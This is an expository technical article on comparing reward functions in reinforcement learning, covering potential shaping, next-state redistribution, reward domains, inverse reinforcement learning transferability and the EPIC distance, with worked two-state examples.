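# Measuring the distance between reward functions that depend on state, action and next state

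## What a comparison of two reward functions has to do

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *reward function* assigns a number, the reward, to every step the agent takes. This function is easy to write for a board game, where the agent can get a point for winning and nothing otherwise, but harder for most other tasks. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that even getting a robot to push a peg into a hole, guided by camera images, usually takes a reward function fitted to data. Fitting a reward function to data, such as demonstrations of the task or people's judgements about which of two attempts went better, is called reward learning.

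A *reward distance* is a number computed directly from two reward functions, without training an agent on either. It measures how far a learned reward function is from the one people had in mind. The three main reward distances are EPIC, DARD and STARC. Their formulas look quite different, but they all follow the same plan, which makes sense once it's clear which differences between two reward functions matter.

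### States, actions, returns and regret

The standard model of the agent's situation is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for where the agent starts, and *dynamics*, which are the probabilities that taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.) At each step the agent takes an action a in its current state s and moves to a next state s'. The triple (s,a,s') is a *transition*, and the reward function R assigns it a number R(s,a,s').

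The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. It equals R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + ⋯. With γ = 0.9, a constant reward of r per step gives a return of r/(1 − 0.9) = 10r.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, in each state. A reward function gives each policy an expected return, and sorting all policies by expected return gives the *policy ordering*, with the optimal policies at the top. Two reward functions can have the same optimal policies but order the rest differently, which matters because training often ends before it finds an optimal policy. *Regret* is the true reward that people lose when they choose a policy using some other reward function.

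Suppose there are two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, x and y, with γ = 0.9. The true reward for x is +1 on arriving in state 1 and −1 on arriving in state 2, while the reward for y is always 0.5. From either state, x leads to state 1 with probability 0.9, and y leads to each state with equal probability. Then x earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 per step on average. The expected return is 8 for always taking x and 5 for always taking y, so always taking x is optimal, and a faulty reward function that leads the agent to always take y results in a regret of 3.

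### Testing a reward by training on it

Researchers usually check a learned reward function by training a policy on it and looking at some runs of that policy, or *rollouts*. If they have the true reward, they also add up how much of it the policy collects. This method appeals to them because good behaviour is the ultimate goal, but it takes a lot of computation, since every candidate reward function needs its own training run. Gleave and colleagues make the more serious objection that it can make a good reward function look bad or a bad one look good.

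Reinforcement learning doesn't always find a good policy, even when the reward function is perfect. If a trained policy scores poorly, we can't tell from the score alone whether the problem was the reward function or the training.

A bad reward function can look good in testing if its mistake never comes up. Suppose the user prefers state A to B and B to C. The learned reward also ranks A first, but ranks C above B. In the test environment the agent goes to A, as the user wants. If the agent is then deployed where it can't reach A, it goes to C, the user's least favourite of the three. More rollouts in the test environment would not have exposed the mistake, because a competent agent there never has to choose between B and C.

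The same thing can happen when only the transition probabilities change and nothing becomes unreachable. Gleave and colleagues give two reward functions on a 3 × 3 grid, "Path" and "Cliff", that have the same optimal policy if every move goes where the agent intends. If moves can slip sideways, the optimal policy for Cliff takes a penalty of 1 to go along the top row, well away from a square with a penalty of 4, and the two reward functions no longer have the same optimal policy.

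An easier check is to score the learned reward function on examples held out of the training data. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is also inadequate. Good accuracy on the held-out examples only guarantees accuracy on similar transitions. A policy that maximizes the learned reward will seek out other transitions where that reward is high, and nobody has checked whether the reward is correct there.

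Direct comparison avoids the training run but requires a reference reward. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends it for datasets that contain ground-truth rewards. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that such rewards are rare outside benchmarks, but a proxy reward trained on a larger set of human data can be used in place of the true one.

### Three changes that leave the policy ordering alone

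Plenty of reward functions look different and amount to the same thing. There are three basic ways for this to happen.

*Positive scaling* multiplies the reward function by a constant c > 0. This multiplies every return by c, so the order of the policies stays the same under any dynamics.

*Potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ (the "potential") is any function that assigns a number to each state. The agent receives γΦ(s') on entering a state and loses Φ(s') one step later, when discounting has reduced that loss to γΦ(s'). These terms cancel along a run, so the infinite discounted sum of the additions is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The policy does not affect the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and preserves the ranking of policies.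 This result does not depend on the transition probabilities, so it holds under any dynamics. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) therefore treats rewards that differ by shaping as equivalent even when the environment changes.

It does mention γ, though. Put Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 10 in the two-state example. With γ = 0.9, the agent gains 9 on entering state 2 and loses 10 on leaving it, and after discounting these cancel. If someone then reuses the shaped reward with a discount factor of 0.99, they don't: each step the agent spends in state 2 now costs 0.9. (Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping, with Φ equal to c/(γ − 1) in every state.)

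*Next-state redistribution* changes how the reward varies with s' while keeping its average over next states fixed for each state and action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) defined it in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and the papers call it "S'-redistribution". It doesn't change any policy's expected return, because that return depends on the reward only through these averages. The averages depend on how likely each next state is, so this holds only under the dynamics used to compute them. Transitions that are impossible under those dynamics don't affect the averages, so their rewards can take any value.

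Here is the true reward in the two-state example beside a shaped version and a redistributed one.

| Transition | True reward | Shaped, with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 10 | Redistributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, from 1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| x, from 1 to 2 | −1 | 8 | 1.7 |
| x, from 2 to 1 | 1 | −9 | 0.7 |
| x, from 2 to 2 | −1 | −2 | 1.7 |
| y, from 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y, from 1 to 2 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
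| y, from 2 to 1 | 0.5 | −9.5 | 0.5 |
| y, from 2 to 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Starting from state 1, "always x" has an expected return of 8 under the shaped rewards and "always y" has 5, the same as before, even though the shaped column looks like a different task. From state 2 the expected returns are −2 and −5, so the gap is again 3.

In the redistributed column, taking x and arriving in state 2 earns more than arriving in state 1, which reverses the true order. This makes no difference under the original dynamics, because the average reward for x is still 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1.7 = 0.8. If x instead leads to state 1 only half the time, its true average drops to 0, and "always y" becomes the best policy, with a return of 5. But the redistributed average for x rises to 1.2, so an agent that trains on it keeps taking x, and the regret is 5.

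Skalse and Abate (2024) give a more striking case in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. On a slippery grid, an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and likewise for the other directions. They construct two reward functions that both give an average reward of 1 for trying to go right and −1 for trying to go left on this grid. Without the slipperiness, one rewards going right and the other rewards going left.

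### Are there any other harmless changes?

Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for a given discount factor γ and given dynamics, two reward functions have the same policy ordering exactly when some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and next-state redistribution turns the first into the second. The result assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that every state is reachable.

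None of the three changes can reorder the policies, because each turns the expected return J into aJ + b, with a > 0 and the same a and b for every policy.

The other direction takes more work to prove. The argument is roughly that each policy has a discounted count of how often it makes each transition. Its expected return is the sum of these counts times the rewards, so it is a linear function of the counts. If two linear functions put all the policies in the same order, one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Scaling accounts for the multiple and shaping for the constant. The last step is to find all the reward functions that give every policy the *same* return as a given one. Skalse and Abate work out the dimension of that space, find that shaping and redistribution fill a space of the same dimension, and conclude that these two transformations produce all such reward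 functions.

In the two-state example, most of the information in the table above is irrelevant to behaviour under the example's dynamics. A reward function there is a list of eight numbers, one per transition. Redistribution can move it in four independent directions and shaping in another two. That leaves two numbers that affect the policy ordering (roughly, how much better x is than y in each of the two states). Since scale doesn't matter either, only a direction in a plane remains.

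If the dynamics aren't fixed, shaping and scaling still preserve the optimal policies, but redistribution may not. According to Gleave and colleagues, who credit Ng, Harada and Russell, for any added term other than shaping there is some reward function and some dynamics for which no policy is optimal both before and after the term is added. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives a related test for a fixed set of transitions. An added term preserves the optimal policies of every reward function exactly when every policy is optimal under that term alone. Such a term also preserves the whole ordering of policies.

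Some pairs of reward functions can agree under all dynamics even though they differ by more than shaping and scaling. Skalse and Abate describe a pair that reward only one action in one state. Under the first reward function, the action earns 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves to a second state; under the other, the two values are swapped. Whatever the dynamics, the action's average reward is positive under both, so both favour policies that take it more often and sooner. If two reward functions must agree about every probability distribution over runs from a given start, including distributions that no policy could produce, then they can differ only by shaping and scaling.

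### Canonicalize, normalize, measure

The L2 distance between two reward functions, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences over all transitions, doesn't reliably show whether they order policies the same way. In the two-state example, the true reward is 20.1 from ten times itself and 19.1 from its shaped version, though all three have the same policy ordering under any dynamics. But 0.01 times the true reward and −0.01 times the true reward are only 0.045 apart, and their policy orderings are exact opposites. Skalse and Abate make the general point that rescaling can make the distance between equivalent rewards arbitrarily large and the distance between opposite rewards arbitrarily small.

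A distance between reward functions should be a *pseudometric*, a function d that is never negative, is zero between any object and itself, is symmetric, and obeys the triangle inequality, d(x,z) ≤ d(x,y) + d(y,z). An ordinary metric must also be positive between any two different objects, which is unsuitable here because the true reward and its shaped version should be at distance zero. The triangle inequality also helps when querying the true reward takes a lot of resources. Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a proxy once, within distance ε of the true reward. The distance from any learned reward to the true one is then at most its distance to the proxy plus ε.

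Skalse and colleagues write the procedure for building such a distance in a general form, with three steps.

1. **Canonicalize.** Map each reward function to a standard representative of all those that differ from it only by the additive changes one has decided to ignore (shaping, and perhaps redistribution). This is like reducing fractions to lowest terms: 2/4 and 3/6 look different, and both become 1/2. The map should be linear. It should send two reward functions to the same place exactly when they differ by the ignored changes, because otherwise it would erase real disagreements too.
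2. **Normalize.** Divide the canonical reward by its own size, such as its L2 length. This removes positive scaling. If the canonical reward is zero on every transition, leave it at zero.
3. **Measure.** Take an ordinary distance between the two results. Half the L2 distance is convenient, since it then runs from 0, for equivalent rewards, to 1, for a reward and its negative.

The first step, removing the shaping, has to come before the second, dividing by length. In the example, the true reward has an L2 length of about 2.2 and the shaped version has one of about 18.2. Dividing by these lengths first and removing the shaping afterwards would produce two canonical rewards of very different sizes, and so a positive distance between equivalent rewards. EPIC and DARD combine the last two steps by taking a correlation between the canonical rewards. Skalse and colleagues show that for EPIC this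 is equivalent to normalizing the canonical rewards and then halving the L2 distance between them.

The main decision, made in step one, is whether to ignore next-state redistribution. EPIC and DARD remove only shaping in that step, while STARC also removes redistribution. If the learned reward will only ever be used under one set of dynamics, removing both is right, because the rewards in the table's true and redistributed columns produce identical behaviour under those dynamics and the distance between them should be zero. If the dynamics may change, removing both would give those two rewards a distance of zero despite a regret of 5. This decision arises only because the reward depends on s', since a reward function that takes just the state and action has nothing to redistribute.

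## Choosing whether the reward depends on the state, the action or the next state

A reward function can depend on only the agent's current state, R(s), on the state and action, R(s,a), or on the whole transition, R(s,a,s'). The input it takes is its *reward domain*. Comparing two reward functions also requires choosing a domain, which can differ from that of the learned reward function.

R(s,a,s') is the obvious choice for the comparison because it also covers rewards that depend only on the state, or on the state and action. A reward R(s) is a transition reward with the same value for every a and s', so the same calculation can compare a state-only model with a true reward that depends on the next state. Gleave and colleagues also require equivalent rewards to match on every triple (s,a,s'), including transitions that never happen in training. People usually know the states, the actions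 and the discount factor exactly, but they learn the dynamics only by interacting with the environment, and a transition that is impossible in training may be possible in deployment.

Choosing the domain of the learned reward is harder. A narrow domain leaves less for the data to determine, but the true reward may depend on variables that the domain leaves out.

### What the next state adds in a fixed environment

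Letting the reward depend on the next state, as well as the state and action, adds nothing as long as the dynamics stay the same. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that one can replace any R(s,a,s') by its average over next states, E[R(s,a,S')], where S' is the random next state. This leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concludes that R(s,a) is enough for choosing actions, because an agent can influence its next state and its reward only through its action. R(s,a,s') is common in model-based methods, where the agent predicts individual transitions.

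A state-only reward could pay the agent on leaving a state, R(s), or on arriving in one, R(s'). These turn out to be equivalent. Shape R(s) with the potential Φ = R, and the two copies of R(s) cancel:

R(s) + γR(s') − R(s) = γR(s').

Dividing by γ then gives R(s'). Shaping and positive scaling both preserve the policy ordering under any dynamics, so the ordering is the same whether the agent receives a state's reward on entering or leaving it. Rewards received on leaving add up to R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + ⋯, and γR(s') adds up to the same sum without R(s₀), which no policy can affect.

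Adding states can even turn a transition reward into a state-only reward. Suppose each state of the two-state example also records the action that led to it. Then "arrived in 1 by x" can have reward 1, "arrived in 2 by x" can have reward −1, and the two states that the agent reaches by y can each have reward 0.5. Because of this trick, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* treats the choice of domain as mostly a formality when someone is writing down a task. When someone is learning the reward, though, there may be no data about the extra states. Restricting the domain then amounts to assuming that the true reward ignores the next state.

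### What goes wrong when the dynamics change

Suppose that in training the actions in the two-state example don't affect where the agent goes. From either state, x and y both lead to each state with probability 1/2. As before, x earns a reward of 1 or −1, depending on the next state, and y always earns 0.5. The expected return is then 0 for always taking x and 5 for always taking y.

Suppose we now fit a model of the form R(s,a) to labelled transitions by minimizing squared error. Half the labels for x are 1 and half are −1. The number c that minimizes ½(c − 1)² + ½(c + 1)² is their average, so the model learns 0 for x. It learns 0.5 for y. In the training environment, an agent that uses the model picks y, which is optimal there, so its regret in rollouts would be zero.

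Then the dynamics change to the original ones, under which x leads to state 1 with probability 0.9 and has an expected reward of 0.8 per step. The model's values are still 0 and 0.5, so the agent keeps picking y, with a regret of 3. This is the largest possible regret, because always taking y is now the worst policy. More training data of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because a model of this form can't represent that the reward for x differs between the two states.

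Here is what models with other domains would learn from the same labels, if the training data contain x and y equally often.

| Domain of the model | Learned values | Choice and regret in training | Choice and regret after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(s) | 0.25 in both states | tie, up to 5 | tie, up to 3 |
| R(s') | 0.75 on arriving in 1, −0.25 in 2 | tie, up to 5 | x, 0 |
| R(s,a) | 0 for x, 0.5 for y | y, 0 | y, 3 |
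| R(s,a,s') | the true rewards | y, 0 | x, 0 |

The R(s') model gets the last column right by luck. If y always paid 0.9, y would be the better action after the change, but the R(s') model would still pick x. (It may look odd that R(s) and R(s') give different results after the proof that they are equivalent. The proof says that one state-only reward describes the same task whether it pays on leaving or on arriving. Fitting labels to s and fitting them to s' produces two different rewards.)

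*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022), which introduced DARD, gives two such reasons for working with transitions. In highly stochastic environments, knowing the next state can make the reward easier to learn. In the example, the R(s,a) model has a squared error of 1 on every x transition, however much data it is trained on, while the labels contain no noise for a model that takes s' as input. The reward may also be a simple function of (s,a,s') without being a simple function of (s,a). If a robot earns a point when its ball lands in a basket, the next state shows whether it did, but a model of R(s,a) has to learn the physics of the throw.

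### Shaping needs the next state

Wulfe and colleagues' main reason is that equivalence up to shaping is only possible for rewards that depend on the whole transition. The proof is short. Suppose R₁ and R₂ both have the form R(s,a), and suppose they differ only by scaling and shaping on every triple:

R₂(s,a) = cR₁(s,a) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for all s, a and s'.

If s and a are fixed and s' varies, the left side, cR₁(s,a) and Φ(s) don't change, so γΦ(s') can't change either. Since γ is positive, Φ has the same value k in every state, and the shaping term is the constant γk − k. The same argument works for R(s). So within the narrower domains, two rewards that are equivalent in this sense can differ only by a positive scale and a constant shift.

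This might suggest that a narrow domain gets rid of shaping, but the proof requires the equation to hold for *every* s'. Learning from behaviour in one environment only requires it to hold on average, under that environment's dynamics. If we average a shaped reward over next states, the shaping term becomes

γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s).

This no longer mentions s', so it fits into R(s,a). But the expectation has the training dynamics built into it.

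With Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 10 as before, E[Φ(S')] is 5 for both actions in training, so the averaged shaping adds 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 to every reward in state 1 and 4.5 − 10 = −5.5 to every reward in state 2. Added to the learned averages, this gives 4.5 for x and 5 for y in state 1, and −5.5 for x and −5 for y in state 2. In training, y is still better by 0.5. After the change, the shaping term for x in state 1 should be 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9, but the stored value is still 4.5. The stored rewards are 10 higher in state 1 than in state 2, and the probability of reaching state 1 is now 0.4 higher with x than with y. Choosing x over y therefore gains 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6 on the next step and loses only 0.5 on the current one, so an agent trained on the stored rewards switches to x.

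The agent chooses the right action here only because of the sign of Φ. With Φ(2) = −10, it would have stayed with y. In training, all these rewards have the same optimal policy as the plain averages. If we had kept the shaping term as a function of s', it would not have changed the optimal policy under either set of dynamics.

When the dynamics are deterministic, the state and action determine s', so R(s,a) can absorb any shaping, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* notes. The problem also comes up with robot-style policies. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) learns a reward R(s,a) from demonstrations and proves that this reward ranks the actions within each state correctly but has an unknown offset in each state. The offset is not necessarily a shaping term, and it can change the optimal policy when the agent has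 to plan across several states.

### The argument for state-only rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) argue that a reward learned this way should depend only on the state if people want to use it under new dynamics.

Their method, adversarial IRL, trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and trains the agent to fool the classifier. The reward function is part of the classifier. If it can depend freely on the state and action, at the optimum it equals the expert's *advantage* function, which measures how much better an action is than the expert's usual performance from that state. For an expert who always acts optimally, the advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. In the two-state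 training environment it is 0 for y and −0.5 for x. An agent can get the maximum of 0 per step by copying the expert's action in every state, whatever the dynamics are, so after the change it goes on taking y.

Fu and colleagues also give an example with three states, S, A and B. In S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and the agent returns to S from either. The true reward is +1 in A and −1 in B, so the agent should always take a in S. A learned R(s,a) can give these rewards one step earlier, with +1 for taking a in S and −1 for taking b. The best policy in the training environment is the same under both rewards. But if the two actions are swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, the learned reward is still +1 for a, and an agent that maximizes it will keep going to B.

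Their remedy is to split the learned reward into g(s) + γh(s') − h(s). The function h captures the shaping, and only g, which depends on the state alone, is transferred. Training still uses the next state. In their experiments, g transferred to new dynamics, but the state-action version did not.

They back this up with a theorem. Suppose the true reward is state-only, and a learned state-only reward produces the same policy as the true one in training. (The theorem is about "soft" policies, which give every action some probability and favour the better ones.) Then, for some function f of states,

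R_learned(s) − R_true(s) = γE[f(S')] − f(s).

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so every action available in s must lead to the same expected value of f. If the dynamics are deterministic, all the states the agent can reach from s in one step must have the same f. Two states are *linked* if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked to each other, a condition Fu and colleagues call *decomposability*, then f is constant and the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant. The learned reward will then have the right optimal policies under any dynamics.

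Fu and colleagues also make a claim that is too strong, a converse stating that any reward with the right optimal policy under all dynamics must be state-only. The reward γR(s') depends on the next state, yet it has the same optimal policies as R(s) under all dynamics because it is a shaped version of R(s). Their proof uses the example with A and B, where the learned reward has the form R(s,a). If that reward had depended on the next state instead, with +1 for arriving in A and −1 for arriving in B, the agent would have switched to b after the swap. Their example is therefore a good argument against R(s,a), but not against R(s,a,s').

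### The trouble with transition rewards is a different one

If the only data are demonstrations from one environment, R(s,a,s') has a serious weakness. The data can't rule out next-state redistribution, which changes the rewards for individual next states but keeps the average reward of each state-action pair the same in that environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that this leaves some average rewards in deployment completely undetermined. For any true reward, any training and deployment dynamics, and any values chosen for the state-action pairs whose next-state probabilities differ between the two, some redistributed reward looks identical to the true one in training and has the chosen values as its averages in deployment.

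In the two-state example, suppose we infer from behaviour in training that x is worth 0 on average. For any c, a reward of c for arriving in state 1 and −c for arriving in state 2 fits this. After the change, x is worth 0.9c − 0.1c = 0.8c. The true value of c is 1, but c = −1 fits the training behaviour equally well and makes x worth −0.8. The general proof has the same form. Each state-action pair gives one linear equation for training and one for deployment. Two different probability distributions are always linearly independent, so some reward satisfies both equations.

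This result depends on the data as well as the domain. It applies to anything one can compute from a policy's expected returns after each action, including demonstrations. Labelled rewards avoid the problem on the transitions they cover, and comparisons between fragments of behaviour can avoid it too. If people compare fragments of any length, and make mistakes at a rate that depends in a known way on the difference in return, then with unlimited data their choices determine the reward of every possible transition. The known error rate is a strong assumption, but if it holds, a wide domain can be a good choice for comparison data and a poor one for demonstrations.

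### How much does a state-only reward really fix?

The theorem's conditions often fail, so it applies less widely than it may seem to. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple case, a grid on which every action moves the agent to an adjacent square. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, white squares lead only to black ones and black squares only to white ones. No square leads to both colours, so no white square is ever linked, in the theorem's sense, to a black one.

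A state-only reward can then still contain hidden shaping. With γ = 0.9, for example, the reward could include an extra 9 on every white square and −10 on every black one. In training, these additions are the shaping term for a potential of 0 on white squares and 10 on black ones, so they cancel out no matter what the agent does. If the agent can stay on a white square in deployment, it collects an extra 9 per step, for a discounted total of 90. Adding a "stay" action in training would have linked all the squares and prevented this. The *Primer* could not determine whether decomposability holds in standard benchmarks such as Atari games and MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robot control. It also notes that many environments are stochastic and that adversarial IRL may not reach the optimum the theory assumes.

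Randomness causes a further problem. Cao and colleagues note that Fu and colleagues' condition is imprecise about the role of actions, and that on some readings it isn't sufficient. In their counterexample, every transition is possible, so all the states are linked, but there is only one action. We learn nothing about the reward from watching an expert who has no choices. The two-state training environment has the same flaw, even though it has two actions. Both states are linked, but x and y lead to the same states with the same probabilities, so demonstrations there can't reveal a state-only reward.

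Cao and colleagues replace decomposability with a different condition. The true state-only reward can be recovered up to a constant if and only if a function f must be constant whenever, in each state, all actions give the same E[f(S')]. In the two-state example after the change, equal expectations mean that 0.9f(1) + 0.1f(2) = 0.5f(1) + 0.5f(2), so f(1) = f(2) and the condition holds.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that several later studies got poor transfer from Fu and colleagues' method. They propose another condition, which is that P − I should have rank one less than the number of states, where P is the matrix of state-to-state probabilities when the expert is acting and I is the identity matrix. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes cases that are decomposable but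 fail this rank condition. Zhang and colleagues show that large random matrices almost always satisfy it, and conclude that the poor transfer comes from variance in the reinforcement learning algorithm, not from the state-only framework.

The rank condition isn't sufficient either, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose we add a third state to the example, which the agent enters with probability 1/3 whatever it does, and x and y divide the other 2/3 differently between states 1 and 2. P − I then has rank 2, but no action affects how often the agent is in the third state, so the expert behaves the same way whatever the reward there is. If an action can lead to that state in deployment, the learned reward for it may be badly wrong. Algorithm variance may well partly explain the poor results, but the framework's limits may also contribute.

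### Demonstrations from several environments

One can collect more varied data instead of narrowing the reward's domain. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under two different discount factors or sets of dynamics can determine a reward R(s,a) up to a constant, if the two environments differ enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the condition for recovering R(s,a) from two experts is equivalent to the condition for recovering a state-only reward from one.

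These results assume that we know the experts' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the same conditions don't guarantee transfer when we only have demonstrations. With a finite sample, it matters how far apart the two sets of dynamics are, which a rank condition doesn't measure. The paper measures this distance with principal angles, which generalize the angle between two lines to larger spaces. It gives conditions under which two sufficiently different experts are enough for transfer to any dynamics, and others under which one expert is enough for small changes in the dynamics.

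Expert demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect, so the learner in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) chooses which dynamics to see next. It first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a reasonable estimate, then picks those that most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. The paper's guarantee covers transfer to any dynamics, and its rate doesn't depend on the number of available environments.

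Even then, the reward isn't fully determined. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the reward to be transferred is defined only after one chooses a normalization, which is a rule for picking one of the rewards that fit.

Determining transition rewards would take even more environments. From each set of dynamics, we learn at most one average for each state and action, which gives one linear equation. To determine R(s,a,s') for a given s and a, we need as many linearly independent next-state distributions as there are next states. In the two-state example, two environments could be enough for x, since only rewards of 1 and −1 give averages of 0 and 0.8. But y leads to each state with probability 1/2 in both environments, so its two rewards could be any pair with an average of 0.5.

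### Which domain to choose

| Domain | What it can express | What demonstrations in one environment leave open | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(s) or R(s') | How good each state is, but not what an action costs | A constant, if the actions have enough influence on the next state; otherwise more | The task is about reaching or keeping certain states, and the data are demonstrations |
| R(s,a) | Also the costs of actions; outcomes only as averages | One number for each state | The dynamics won't change, or there are demonstrations from several environments and the true reward doesn't depend on the outcome |
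| R(s,a,s') | Anything that depends on a single step | Shaping and next-state redistribution | The data contain rewards or comparisons for individual transitions, and the dynamics may change |

The third column assumes an expert who follows a soft policy with a known amount of randomness, which fixes the scale of the reward.

R(s,a) is the riskiest choice when the dynamics may change. It can include shaping averaged over the training environment's transitions, but it can't give different rewards to different outcomes of the same action in the same state. A state-only reward is safer if the true reward depends only on the state, and people should have a reason from the task itself to believe that. "Keep the robot upright" is probably such a task, but "get there without wasting fuel" isn't unless the state includes the fuel level.

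## Removing shaping without a model of the environment: EPIC

Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It ignores only potential shaping and positive scaling, which don't change the optimal policies under any dynamics. Computing it requires the states, the actions, the discount factor and a way to query both reward functions, but not the transition probabilities.

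### The canonical reward

First pick a distribution over states and a distribution over actions. (In the two-state example, both will be uniform.) Draw two states S and S' from the state distribution and an action A from the action distribution, all independently of each other. The canonical form of a reward function R is then

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')].

This is easier to read with a shorthand. Let m(s) = E[R(s,A,S')], the average reward for leaving s by a random action and landing in a random state, and let m̄ be the average of m over all states. Then

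C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γm̄.

Suppose R is shaped with a potential Φ that is high in some state. Shaping lowers the reward for every transition out of that state by the potential. This lowers the state's average reward m by the same amount, so subtracting m(s) cancels the loss. Shaping also raises the reward for every transition into the state by γ times the potential, and adding γm(s') cancels this gain because m(s') has dropped by the potential. The last term, −γm̄, only shifts all the rewards by a constant, so that C(R) averages to zero when S, A and S' are independent.

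The term γm(s') − m(s) is a shaping term with potential m, and adding a constant is also shaping. So C(R) is a shaped version of R and has the same policy ordering as R whatever the dynamics are.

### Checking that Φ cancels

Let Φ̄ be the average of Φ over the state distribution. Replacing R(s,a,s') with R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) changes each term of the formula as follows.

| Term | What the shaping adds to it |
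|---|---|
| R(s,a,s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| E[γR(s',A,S')] | γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s') |
| −E[R(s,A,S')] | −γΦ̄ + Φ(s) |
| −E[γR(S,A,S')] | −γ²Φ̄ + γΦ̄ |

Everything in the right-hand column cancels. In the last row, S and S' need to have the same distribution, so that both contribute the same Φ̄.

Take the transition from state 1 to state 2 by action x. Its true reward is −1, and its shaped reward in the earlier table, with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 10, is 8. The shaped rewards average 4.75 on leaving state 1, −5.25 on leaving state 2, and −0.25 overall, so the canonical reward is

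8 + 0.9 × (−5.25) − 4.75 − 0.9 × (−0.25) = −1.25.

The true rewards average 0.25 over transitions out of either state, so their canonical form is R + 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.9 × 0.25 = R − 0.25. For this transition, that is also −1.25.

### The formula asks about impossible transitions

S' doesn't depend on s or A, so computing m(s) requires the reward for going from s to every state by every action. In most environments, nearly all of these transitions are impossible. A 3 × 3 grid with five actions (four moves and staying put) has 9 × 5 × 9 = 405 triples of state, action and next state. If moves are deterministic, only 45 of them can happen, and the other 360 include jumps across the grid.

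If we drew S' from the real dynamics instead, the average of Φ(S') would depend on the state the agent is leaving and the action it takes. Φ̄ would then no longer be the same number in every row of the table, and the rows wouldn't cancel.

Since the formula doesn't use the dynamics, the canonical reward is the same for every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, including a deployment environment where more transitions are possible. The drawback, raised by Wulfe and colleagues, is that a learned reward function may give meaningless values for transitions unlike any in its training data.

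A single wrong reward value has little effect on the correction terms if the distributions are broad. If the learned reward for one triple is off by λ, the correction terms change by at most λ(1 + γp)qr, where p and r are the probabilities that the state distribution gives to the triple's first and last states, and q is the probability of its action. For the 3 × 3 grid, with uniform distributions and γ = 0.99, this is about 0.025λ. But a model trained only on possible transitions may be wrong about all 360 impossible ones, and those errors may not average out.

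### What happens to rewards with a narrower domain

For a reward that depends only on the current state, m(s) is R(s) itself. Writing R̄ for its average over states, the canonical form is

R(s) + γR(s') − R(s) − γR̄ = γ(R(s') − R̄).

Canonicalization therefore turns a reward for being in a state into a reward for arriving in one. A reward R(s'), which is already given on arrival, becomes R(s') − R̄. The two canonical forms differ only by the factor γ, so the distance between them is zero. This is the correct result because R(s) and R(s') are equivalent.

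For a reward R(s,a), m(s) is the average reward over actions in s, and the canonical form is

[R(s,a) − m(s)] + γ[m(s') − m̄].

The first bracket measures how much better the action is than an average action in the same state. The second measures how much better the next state is than an average state. Unless m is the same in every state, the result depends on s' even though R doesn't. This is why EPIC needs the wider domain (s,a,s') even to compare two rewards of the form R(s,a).

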